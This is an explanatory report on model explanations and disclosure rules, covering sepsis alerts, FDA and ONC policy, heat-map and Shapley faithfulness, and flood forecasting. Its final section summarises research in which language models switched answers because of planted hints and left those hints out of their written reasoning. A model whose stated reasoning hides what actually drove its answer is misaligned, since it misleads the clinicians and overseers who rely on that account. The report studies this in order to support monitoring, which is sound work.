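A forecast that always gave the river's long-term flood frequency would be calibrated but useless for warnings, because it would never change. Local calibration is also hard to check for rare events. If three floods followed 20 forecasts of 30%, the model might seem to overestimate the risk, but even with perfect calibration, three or fewer floods would occur about 11% of the time. Agencies can pool results from many rivers, but this may hide a fault in the forecasts for one of them, which makes it more valuable for a local forecaster to check the inputs.

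A real manager would also have to decide how to count deaths and whether a false alarm would make people less willing to leave next time. The manager may also be able to wait for another forecast. AIFS ENS produces one every six hours, so if the evacuation takes eight hours, the manager can see at least one more before deciding.

### What agencies require

The Hurricane Center tests new models before using them in operational decisions, and the US Government Performance and Results Act holds it to a target for accuracy. In 2025, the target for the average error of its two-day Atlantic track forecasts was 52 nautical miles, and the actual error was 53.4. The target applies to the official forecast, whichever models the forecasters used, and does not require an explanation of any of them.

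ECMWF has offered forecasters a series of webinars on its learned models, covering how they work, their known issues, their accuracy and case studies (Haiden, 2025). These topics are close to what the American forecasters said they wanted. In Asia and the Pacific, the intergovernmental Typhoon Committee held a workshop where 29 experts from 11 members discussed AI in cyclone forecasting, including what users need, but the workshop set no binding rules.

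No binding rule appears to require a learned weather or flood model to explain its individual forecasts to forecasters or emergency managers. The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes emergency dispatch but does not name weather or flood forecasting. ECMWF publishes its fault lists as part of its service to users, but a warning agency that relies on a private company's model may have to negotiate a contract that provides the same information and notice of any change to the model or its inputs.

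## Hospital sepsis alerts and the rules on what clinicians are told

Weather agencies mostly decide for themselves how much to publish about a learned model's faults. American hospitals have had a federal rule since January 2025 that requires suppliers of certified patient-record software to tell users how they built and tested any predictive tool they include. The government has repealed this requirement, effective 28 December 2026, partly because it found no evidence that anyone used the information. Sepsis alerts are a useful case for judging that decision because hospitals use them widely and researchers have measured how often they are wrong.

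### Why hospitals want early warning

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to a severe infection damages its own organs. It accounts for about 1.7 million adult hospital stays a year in the United States, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, and each hour of delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in mortality. Treatment usually starts with antibiotics and fluids, which most hospitals can give within minutes of deciding to treat.

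It is hard to recognise which patients need antibiotics for sepsis. A fast pulse, fever or low blood pressure may be an early sign of sepsis, but patients can also have these signs after surgery, or because they are bleeding or dehydrated. Staff will treat some patients too late if they wait for certainty, but will give many people antibiotics they don't need if they treat everyone with these signs.

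### From a patient's record to an alert

Epic Systems, a large supplier of patient-record software, has released two versions of a sepsis model. The current version works as follows:

1. Every 15 minutes, the software collects the latest information in the patient's record, including age, diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs, nurses' assessments and medicines.
2. The model turns this information into a score between 0 and 100.
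3. If the score passes a threshold, the software alerts staff.
4. The hospital can silence further alerts about the same patient for a few hours.

A patient's score might rise from 12 at 14:00 to 25 at 14:15 because the laboratory has just reported a high lactate level, a sign that tissues may be short of oxygen.

The first version, released in 2018, was a logistic regression, which has this general form:

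risk = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ))

Each x is an item from the record, and each b is a weight fixed during training. Anyone with the weights could follow the calculation, although Epic treated the model as proprietary. The second version, released in 2022, uses gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees whose results the model adds up. Each tree is trained to correct some of the errors left by the earlier ones. A person could read one tree but would struggle to follow the whole series. Hospitals can tune this version on data from their own past patients.

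The version that is harder to read has been more accurate. Epic also changed the inputs and the definition of sepsis when it introduced local tuning, so this does not show that readable models must be worse.

### The 2021 validation

Hundreds of hospitals adopted the first version of Epic's sepsis model before outside researchers had published much about it. In 2021, Wong, Otles and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, of which about 7% involved sepsis. They measured the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63.

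At the threshold studied, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, yet it flagged 18% of all hospital stays. Only 183 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis had both an alert and a delay in getting antibiotics, so the model gave useful warning of very few cases that staff were handling slowly.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports results at other hospitals ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. The results were probably disappointing partly because the first version of the model used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the model was partly repeating the doctor's judgement. A hospital could have spotted this problem from a list of the inputs, without an explanation of any individual score.

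A model that predicts sepsis poorly can still be useful if staff respond well to its alerts. In a randomised trial published in 2022, Tarabichi and colleagues tested the first version of Epic's sepsis model in the emergency department of MetroHealth, a hospital in Cleveland. For about half of the 598 patients, the software showed staff a flag and notified a pharmacist. These patients got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others, and spent slightly more of the following 28 days alive and out of hospital. The trial was small and took place at one hospital, and the pharmacist may have mattered more than the flag, but few sepsis alerts have been tested in a randomised trial.

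### Sepsis Watch and TREWS

Duke University's hospital introduced its own system, Sepsis Watch, in November 2018. Its deep-learning model had been trained on more than 40,000 past admissions. Nurses from the hospital's rapid-response team watched a list of emergency patients ranked by risk and called the doctor about those at high risk. The doctor then decided whether to treat.

The developers put little effort into explaining each score. Sendak, Elish and colleagues argued in 2020 that clinicians already rely on treatments whose mechanisms nobody fully understands, and that trust depends more on evidence and working relationships. The team tested the model on Duke's own patients, involved front-line staff in the design and reported results back to them. It also wrote a one-page "Model Facts" sheet describing the model's purpose, performance and limits and warning against unsuitable uses.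 The early papers describe how Duke introduced the system but do not establish that it reduced deaths.

Johns Hopkins University's Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) gave clinicians more detail. It showed signs that had contributed to the alert and asked a clinician to confirm or dismiss it. Adams, Henry and colleagues reported in 2022 that, among 590,736 patients at five hospitals, TREWS had flagged 6,877 with sepsis before they received antibiotics. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found that death in hospital was 3.3 percentage points less common when a clinician had confirmed the alert within three hours.

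This result is encouraging, but all 6,877 patients had an alert, so the study compared prompt responses with slow or absent ones. It was not a randomised comparison of hospitals with and without TREWS. Clinicians may have responded faster when the diagnosis was obvious or the ward was well staffed, and statistical adjustment cannot fully remove such differences.

Clinicians' use of TREWS is easier to interpret. In a companion study, Henry and colleagues found that clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed 38% of those. Dispatchers in the Copenhagen trial, by contrast, did not clearly change their behavior when they saw an unexplained alert. The reasons TREWS gave may have helped, but clinicians also had more time than dispatchers and were prompted to record an answer. With Sepsis Watch, a nurse got doctors to respond by telephoning them. Neither study varied the explanation while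 keeping the rest of the process the same.

### The evidence in 2026

In 2025, Valan and colleagues tested Duke's model on 205,005 emergency visits at four sites of another health system. It performed well, with AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.96.

Epic's second version is now far more widely used. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, report that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version. The researchers followed 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, starting when each one switched to the new model, and ran the old one silently in the background. The new version did better at every site. Among the patients it correctly flagged, the median alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before staff first ordered antibiotics, a lactate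 test or a culture.

The study measured accuracy and did not test whether the alerts saved lives. It counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics, so it would have missed any case that staff missed. An alert could also have counted as correct because it prompted a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics. The researchers think this effect was small, because the recorded rate of sepsis stayed about the same after the change.

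### How many alerts are true

To compare the sites, the researchers set each threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases. This share is the model's sensitivity. Its specificity is the share of patients without sepsis whom it correctly leaves unflagged. The share of alerts that are true depends on both figures and on how common sepsis is:

share of alerts that are true = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

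At the University of Michigan, the prevalence was 4.1% and the specificity 83%. In 10,000 visits, those figures give:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 246 | 1,630 | 1,876 |
| Not flagged | 164 | 7,960 | 8,124 |
| Total | 410 | 9,590 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,876 flagged patients, 246 (13%) have sepsis. A specificity of 83% means that 17% of patients without sepsis are wrongly flagged, and patients without sepsis are so numerous that these false alarms far outnumber the true cases.

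The same calculation explains a surprising difference between two of the other sites:

| Health system | AUROC | Prevalence | Specificity | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 6.4% | 88% | 26% |
| Emory, Atlanta | 0.90 | 3.5% | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 1.8% | 96% | 20% |

The model distinguished septic from non-septic patients best at MetroHealth, but a flagged patient there was less likely to have sepsis than one in Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. With MetroHealth's sensitivity and specificity but Oregon's prevalence, about half of the flagged patients would have had sepsis. A supplier that advertised only the AUROC would therefore leave out how likely a flagged patient is to have sepsis, which is what a nurse most needs to know about an alert. The review *Transforming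 sepsis management* likewise says that hospitals need the sensitivity and the share of true alerts at the threshold they intend to use.

These figures count each patient once. But the software calculates a score every 15 minutes, so one patient can set off many alerts. When every alert is counted, staff would have to check or silence 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours. If each check took ten minutes, finding that case would take three and a half to six hours. Silencing repeated alerts for eight hours reduces the total, but Wong and colleagues found that the remaining alerts were still mostly false.

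### What a clinician can do with the number

Suppose that a nurse at the Michigan hospital sees an alert. The patient's chance of developing sepsis was about 4% before the alert and is now about 13%. That is probably high enough to justify examining the patient and repeating some measurements. The alert alone is a weak reason to start strong antibiotics, because about seven out of eight such patients would not have sepsis. If the nurse believed that most alerts were true, it might lead to unnecessary treatment. A nurse who has seen ten false alerts in a row might ignore the next one, although at this rate ten consecutive alerts will all be false about a quarter of the time.

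The absence of an alert is also easy to misread. At Michigan, 98% of patients without an alert did not have sepsis, compared with 96% of all patients, so the absence of an alert adds little reassurance. The model missed 40% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

The model caught 60% of the sepsis cases the researchers counted, but only about 42% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Epic advises hospitals not to use scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, and the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour, who made up 30% of cases. Emergency department staff need to know this because many patients with sepsis are already ill when they arrive.

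The raw score means little on its own. The threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a score of 25 would be above the threshold at Michigan and below it at Emory. A doctor who moves between hospitals could easily misjudge a score.

Showing the reasons for a score helps the nurse decide what to check. If the screen lists high lactate and fast breathing, the nurse can check whether the values are correct and whether something else, such as a recent seizure, explains them. But patients who trigger false alerts often have the same abnormal signs, because the model flagged them for those signs. The reasons therefore help most when the nurse knows something that is not in the record. The nurse can judge how much checking to do from the share of alerts that are true.

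### The legal test for decision support

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including some software. In 2016, Congress excluded certain tools that support clinical decisions from this regulation. To qualify, a tool must not analyse medical images or certain signals, must work with medical information, and must support or advise a health professional. The fourth test, quoted by the law firm Hooper Lundy, is that the professional must be able to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

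Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that software passing all four tests is "non-device" decision support, exempt from regulation as a medical device. EASA wants explanations in addition to evidence that a model works, but in the United States a tool that clinicians can check for themselves may avoid FDA review entirely, leaving clinicians to do part of the regulator's job.

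That makes sense for a tool with a simple written rule. If the software recommends a sepsis check whenever lactate exceeds a certain level and blood pressure is low, a doctor can see both values and decide whether the rule is reasonable. With a boosted-tree model, the doctor can confirm the values but cannot tell whether the model weighted them sensibly. According to another law firm, Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, the patient population, the required inputs, and a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the algorithm. A doctor can learn a good deal about the model in general from these items, but cannot tell from them alone why it flagged one patient.

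### The January 2026 revision

The FDA explains how it applies the law in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). It revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 without asking for public comment. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) considers this unusual for changes of this size. The FDA's commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI, although the guidance does not specifically mention AI. The FDA replaced the 6 January version on 29 January.

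Under one change, the FDA will not enforce device requirements against some software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. Pilots' associations, by contrast, oppose single recommendations.

The FDA's treatment of urgent decisions matters more for sepsis. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA said that software for time-critical decisions failed the third test, and it gave software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm as an example of a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that the FDA has moved this limit to the fourth test. The FDA now reasons that a clinician in a hurry may be unable to review the basis for a recommendation. According to the National Law Review, the FDA will also consider how far the software automates the decision, and one passage of the revised guidance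 still applies the old interpretation.

The new position is more logical, because an explanation is useless if nobody has time to read it. But as Covington points out, the FDA still has not said when a decision is time-critical. A supplier could argue that a sepsis alert several hours ahead leaves plenty of time to look through the record, and the FDA could answer that every hour of delay matters. The agency can also review such products as devices, as it did in 2024 when it authorised a sepsis tool called Sepsis ImmunoScore.

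For software that does count as a device, the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published transparency principles in June 2024. The principles cover devices that use machine learning, including those whose models do not change after training. They recommend that developers consider who needs information, what they need and why, and where, when and how to provide it. The information should cover the device's purpose, development, performance and, when available, its logic. The advice is sensible but not binding, and it allows for models whose logic is not explained.

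### Labels for predictive tools

A different body, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), created the binding disclosure rule. ONC sets standards for patient-record software. Certification is voluntary for suppliers, but hospitals need certified software to take part in certain Medicare programmes, and 96% of hospitals had it in 2021. ONC could therefore reach most hospitals without regulating each algorithm as a medical device.

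In a rule published in January 2024, ONC required suppliers to give users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool included in their certified software. These are often called a model card. In a letter about the proposed repeal, the California Attorney General (2026) compared them to a nutrition label. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post, summarises the contents. Applied to a sepsis alert, some of them could be quite useful:

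| Item on the label | What a hospital might learn about a sepsis alert |
|---|---|
| Intended use and patients | Whether the supplier designed it for the emergency department, the wards or both |
| Known risks and limits | That it has no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count |
| Training data | Whether the patients resembled the hospital's own |
| Validation and performance | How often it was right elsewhere |
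| Maintenance and monitoring | Who will notice if it gets worse |

Suppliers also had to manage the risks of these tools and let hospitals add to or change the information. A hospital could in principle have recorded its own test results next to the supplier's.

### The repeal

ONC proposed removing the labels and the risk-management duty in December 2025. It wrote in the proposed rule (Federal Register, 2025) that it had no public evidence of "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" opening, recording or changing any of the information. It also had not seen evidence that the labels had led hospitals to remove a bad algorithm or test one on local data. ONC also cited President Trump's executive order on removing barriers to American AI.

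The original proposal would have removed 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria. The final rule removes 14, according to Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. It still repeals the labels. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report by the congressional audit office, gives the publication date as 28 October 2026 and the main effective date as 28 December.

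A large majority of the public comments on the labels opposed removing them, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some argued that the labels had always been meant mainly for the hospital committees that choose, buy and monitor these tools, not for clinicians at the bedside. The EHR Association (2026), which represents suppliers of health record software, welcomed several changes in the final rule without mentioning the labels.

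### Whether the labels were worth having

It is very plausible that clinicians rarely read the labels. A nurse with a possible sepsis case should be looking at the patient, and 31 items about a model's history would mostly be a distraction. But ONC's evidence is thin. The claim that clinical users lack the time or technical background came from the suppliers, who had to bear the cost. The lack of public evidence is unsurprising, because ONC made its proposal less than a year after the labels became available and nobody had to publish figures on their use. No independent study seems to have counted how often clinicians or committees opened the labels.

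Indirect evidence supports both sides. In a survey published in 2025, Nong and colleagues found that 61% of the hospitals using predictive models had tested the models' accuracy on local data, and 44% had tested for bias. Many hospitals therefore had staff who could have used a label, but a large minority apparently did not check at all. The continued use of Epic's first sepsis model also gives ONC some support. More than 100 organisations had not switched by August 2025, although unfavourable studies had been public since 2021 and a better version had been available since 2022. If they did not switch because of published studies, they might not have switched because of a label inside the software either. They may also have had practical reasons for staying, such as the work of tuning and introducing a new model.

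ONC had originally estimated that transparency could save up to $3 billion over ten years in sepsis care alone, because hospitals would choose models that caught more cases. The Federal Register notice says the benefits were not appearing. Less than a year of use is a short test of a ten-year forecast, but the estimate depended on hospitals reading the information, understanding it and replacing their software, and ONC had little evidence that they would do any of these things.

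The burden is hard to judge. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports the government's savings estimate, but it covers the whole rule, including many requirements unrelated to AI. Suppliers also complained that they had to meet strict requirements that did not apply to other technology companies selling similar tools. This was a fair complaint, but extending the requirements to those companies would have answered it as well as repeal. ONC replied that it lacked the legal power to treat all similar products alike.

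The most serious weakness of a national label is that it cannot show what share of the patients flagged at a particular hospital will have sepsis. In the 2026 study, that share ranged from 13% to 26% across four hospitals, even after each had tuned the model. A label could report all four results and warn that performance varies, but a fifth hospital would still have to measure its own. Wong and colleagues therefore recommend that hospitals validate the model locally before using it. A label makes that work easier by stating how the developer defined sepsis, which patients the developer left out and what results to expect. Without those details, a hospital that gets a poor result may not know whether the cause is the model, its own data or a different definition of sepsis.

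From 28 December, hospitals that want the information will have to ask for it in their contracts. Nonalgorithmic advises them to ask for it with every update as well, and to keep records of the alerts that staff override. Large hospitals may have enough bargaining power and expertise to do this, but small ones will often have neither. In Europe, by contrast, the EU AI Act will require suppliers to state the accuracy and limits of high-risk systems once its postponed obligations apply.

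Records of what staff do with a model's output can reveal more than a label written before the model was in use. Nonalgorithmic gives an example from a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the software approved 62% of requests, and clinicians' reviews raised the figure to 84%. The clinicians therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that the software had not. A hospital could likewise record which sepsis alerts staff dismissed, which of those patients turned out to have sepsis, and which patients with sepsis never had an alert.

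## Whether explanations match what the model does

The Johns Hopkins sepsis system showed clinicians some of the signs behind each alert. They could check whether the patient had those signs, but not whether those signs had raised the score. Researchers have studied this question, called faithfulness, mostly in models that read chest X-rays and in language models. Several popular kinds of explanation have done badly, and some that describe the model correctly still give little warning when the model is wrong.

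### Why the question barely arises for a flight management system

An engineer can explain exactly why the autothrottle works against a pilot who aborts a take-off at 40 knots. The software drives the thrust levers forward until the aircraft reaches 64 knots. This explanation states the rule the software was written to follow, so it would be wrong only if the programmers had made a coding mistake, which tests at 63 and 65 knots would probably reveal. Many pilots did not know the rule or did not think of it in time, but they could have looked it up.

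A learned model has no equivalent because its behaviour comes essentially from data instead of instructions. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues explain this in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), a white paper by engineers from Airbus, Thales and other companies. For *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), for example, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria trained a network to read chest X-rays. It turns each image into 102,400 numbers and combines them into 14 scores, one for each possible finding. Nobody decided what any of the 102,400 numbers should stand for. A display could show them all, but it could not replace them with a label such as "altitude hold", because the network has no list of modes.

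Engineers also lack a full set of requirements to check the network against. *Identifying the "Right" Level of Explanation in a Given Situation* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) reports that specialists consider writing one the hardest part of certifying a neural network. Engineers train a network to recognise pneumonia, for example, because they cannot write down how to do it from the brightness of each pixel.

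Formal mode checking therefore has no modes to search. Mathematical methods can still prove some narrower properties of a network, for example that small changes to an input will not alter the output, but someone must first choose which property to prove. The choice matters because noise too faint for a person to see can make some image models misclassify an object, as McDermid and colleagues note.

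### How software makes a heat map

A heat map is a coloured overlay that marks the parts of an image that supposedly contributed most to a model's output. One of the commonest methods is Grad-CAM. For the X-ray network above, it works as follows:

1. The network reduces the X-ray to a grid of 10 by 10 cells. Each cell holds 1,024 numbers, which record how strongly different visual patterns appear there.
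2. The network has a weight for each pattern and each finding. For a finding such as an enlarged heart, the software multiplies every number in a cell by its weight and adds up the results. The total is that cell's evidence for the finding.
3. The software sets negative totals to zero.
4. It enlarges the grid to the size of the X-ray and gives the cells with the most evidence the strongest colour.

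A made-up network with four cells and two patterns shows the arithmetic. The first pattern has a weight of 2 and the second a weight of −1.

| Part of the image | First pattern | Second pattern | Evidence | Heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 4 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Upper right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lower left | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Lower right | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The network's score is the average of the evidence, which is 2 here, plus a constant. For this type of network, the heat map comes directly from the calculation of the score, except that it leaves out the evidence in the lower left, which counts against the finding. But the map shows only where the evidence is, not what it is, so a bright patch over the heart could mean that the network responded to the heart's size or to a pacemaker wire.

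Other methods measure how much the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, or how much it changes when parts of the image are covered in turn. Models that combine images with text often come with attention maps, which show how heavily the model weights each part of the image when it produces a word. None of these has the exact connection to the score that Grad-CAM has in this network, and Grad-CAM loses it in networks built differently.

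### How Shapley values share out a prediction

To explain predictions made from a table of measurements, many tools use Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory. Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, describe the inputs as players, the prediction as what they win together, and the Shapley value as each player's share.

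To calculate the shares, the software adds the inputs one at a time and records how much each one changes the prediction. The change can depend on which inputs are already there, so the software repeats this for every possible order and takes the average. With two signs, such as high lactate and fast breathing, there are only two orders:

share of lactate = ½ × (risk with lactate alone − risk with neither) + ½ × (risk with both − risk with fast breathing alone)

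Suppose that two sepsis models both give a risk of 0.1 to a patient with neither sign and 0.8 to a patient with both. They differ only when one sign is present:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with neither sign | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Risk with either sign alone | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| Risk with both signs | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Shapley value of each sign | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Risk after removing one sign | 0.2 | 0.45 |

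In model A, lactate adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, which averages 0.35. In model B, it adds 0.35 either way. The two shares add up to 0.7 in both models, the whole rise from 0.1 to 0.8, so the other share is also 0.35 and the bar charts on the screen would be identical.

If the laboratory then reports that it mixed up the blood samples and the patient's lactate is normal, the risk falls to 0.2 in model A but only to 0.45 in model B. If the hospital's alert threshold is 0.4, the alert should disappear with model A and stay with model B, but a nurse could not tell from the chart which would happen. The Shapley values are correct for both models, but they only divide the predicted risk among the inputs, and the nurse needs to know what the risk would be without the abnormal lactate result.

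The ventilator model that Jia and colleagues studied has 25 inputs, which can be present or absent in more than 33 million combinations, so software usually estimates the shares instead of calculating them exactly. The software also has to substitute a value for each "absent" input, because the model cannot run with an input missing, such as heart rate. For a related method, Jia and colleagues substituted the lowest value of each input in their data. Their scores therefore compare patients with an imaginary patient who has the lowest value for every input, and a comparison with a typical patient could have given different scores.

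### Early tests of heat maps

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two checks. In the first, they replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer. This removes what the network learned, so a heat map that stays the same cannot depend on it. In the second, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of the labels, then compared its heat maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

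Grad-CAM and the simplest pixel method passed the test. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed when the model's weights were random. Their maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any training. With two further methods, the shape of a bird was still visible after several layers had become random, although the map's underlying values had changed considerably. People who judge a map by eye may therefore approve one that has little to do with the model. Passing the test is also weak evidence that a map is accurate, because a map can depend on the model and still misrepresent it.

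Medical researchers then compared heat maps with areas that radiologists had marked. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested eight methods on chest X-rays, and each failed at least one of their four criteria. For comparison, they averaged the areas that radiologists had marked for collapsed lungs in other patients, producing a map that took no account of the X-ray in question. Only one method, XRAI, did significantly better than this map, and it failed the randomisation check. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM passed the check this time, so the outcome seems to depend on the network, the images and how similar two maps must be to count as the same.

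*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) tested seven saliency methods against radiologists. A method scored a hit when the hottest point of its saliency map fell inside the correct area. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but its hit rate across ten findings was on average 29% worse than that of radiologists. The network was excellent at recognising tubes, pacemakers and other devices, yet the hottest point fell on the device only 36% of the time.

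Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to know whether the map or the model was at fault. If a network recognises pneumonia from a hospital's mark in the corner of the image, a faithful map should highlight the corner and would fail this test, while a map that highlighted the lung would pass without revealing the problem. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) gives a real example from a set of brain scans, in which earlier researchers could predict tumour type from parts of the image outside the tumour.

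### Heat maps in 2026

More recent studies test faithfulness directly, usually by covering small squares of the image and recording how much the output changes. If the heat map is faithful, covering the hot squares should change the output most. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) applies this test to two common networks and reports correlations of only about 0.20 and 0.14 between Grad-CAM's maps and the effect of covering each square, where 1 would be a perfect match. The paper also presents a new method for finding the diseased area, with a warning that the new method's maps are not explanations of the model.

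Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, studied models that answer questions about X-rays in words. In three versions of Google's MedGemma, the correlation between the attention a square received and how much it mattered ranged from −0.05 to −0.17 on the main set of images, so the attention maps tended slightly to favour squares that mattered less. On a second set it was about 0.06. LLaVA-RAD had a positive correlation of 0.14, but it gave the same answer 99.1% of the time when it had only the text, so there was almost no use of the image to explain. Two ordinary X-ray networks did better than chance when the researchers compared their maps with radiologists' markings, which suggests that the measurements did not cause the language models' poor results. All the language models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, so the leading commercial models may behave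 differently.

An X-ray with a grey square covering part of it is unlike anything the model saw in training, so the model may react to the square itself as well as to the missing information. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, discusses this problem and others. To check their result, Sadanandan and Behzadan filled the squares in several ways and never got a positive correlation, which makes the result more credible.

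Chapagai and colleagues asked something closer to a clinician's concern: can a heat map show that a particular finding is wrong? They tested two networks at the American hospital that supplied the training images, at Stanford Hospital, and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings that the networks flagged were false, so there were plenty of errors to catch. For each flag, the researchers measured how far the heat map concentrated on the chest:

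concentration = share of the heat map inside the chest ÷ share of the image that the chest covers

A map spread evenly over the whole image scores 1. For the older type of network, the typical score was about 1.6 for correct and wrong flags alike. The table shows how well this score and the network's own confidence separated correct flags from wrong ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Older network | Concentration on the chest | Network's confidence |
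|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Stanford | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Hanoi | 0.62 | 0.69 |

Confidence was only a modest guide to the model's errors, but it was better than the heat-map score everywhere. In Hanoi, a detector that combined the two did worse than one that used confidence measures alone. Concentrated heat maps had been associated with slightly more errors at the training hospital but were associated with fewer in Hanoi, so the rule learned from the training data was wrong there.

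These maps came from the network whose Grad-CAM almost exactly accounts for the score, so their failure to reveal errors was not mainly a failure of faithfulness. False findings usually come from something in the chest that resembles a real one, and a faithful map will highlight it. The test was fairly crude, since a map pointing to the wrong lung would still count as concentrated on the chest, and no radiologists took part. A radiologist who sees the map highlight a harmless scar could recognize the error, but a hospital cannot treat a sensible-looking map as confirmation that the finding is correct.

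### What language models write about their reasoning

Many language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and it is tempting to read this as a record of how they reached the answer. The usual test adds a hint:

1. The researcher asks a multiple-choice question, and the model picks B.
2. The researcher asks again, but adds a hint such as a remark that a professor favours C.
3. If the model now picks C, the hint probably changed its answer.
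4. The researcher checks whether the written reasoning mentions the hint's influence.

If a model answers C because of a hint in the prompt but does not mention the hint, the reader gets an argument for C that leaves out what produced it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints 25% of the time, and that of DeepSeek-R1 39%. Both models are now old. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 models with freely available weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The share of hints mentioned ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size affected the rate less than its family and training did.

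These figures are inexact because they depend on what counts as mentioning a hint. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases produced rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so a five-point difference between two models may mean very little.

A user who sees only the final answer gets even less information. Words related to the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but about 28.6% of the answers. These figures come from a keyword count, so they may include reasoning that mentioned a hint without relying on it. A hospital that tests the full reasoning but shows doctors only the answer would be testing a different explanation from the one they see.

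Newer commercial models are harder to test. *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work on*, a post on the forum LessWrong, covers models including Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5, and GPT and Gemini models. These models show users a summary of their reasoning, so outsiders cannot tell whether a hint missing from the summary was also missing from the reasoning. In the post's tests, models were more faithful when the hint was wrong than when it was right. Young cites an earlier study with a similar pattern, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones, possibly because a model can often support a correct hint with a sound argument and so does not need to mention the hint.

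*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tests models' explanations of their medical answers by deleting from the question the facts that a model cites and checking whether the answer changes. Models sometimes answered correctly while citing facts that made no difference. This test can be too strict, because an answer can depend on two facts and stay the same when either one is deleted. In the two sepsis models, with an alert threshold of 0.4, deleting the lactate result would cancel model A's alert but not model B's, even though lactate raises the predicted risk in both.

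*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) explains that a doctor who grades a model's reasoning can judge whether it is complete and correct, but not whether it produced the answer. Testing that requires changing something and running the model again. The review found at least one medical study that did so, by removing parts of the reasoning, but none that did it for free-text answers about a patient followed over time.

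Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argued that a model's written reasoning can help people notice dangerous behaviour even if it does not match the computation exactly. This is a reasonable argument for having someone monitor the reasoning, but a much weaker one for letting a dispatcher or doctor treat it as the reason for a recommendation.

### What researchers can now verify

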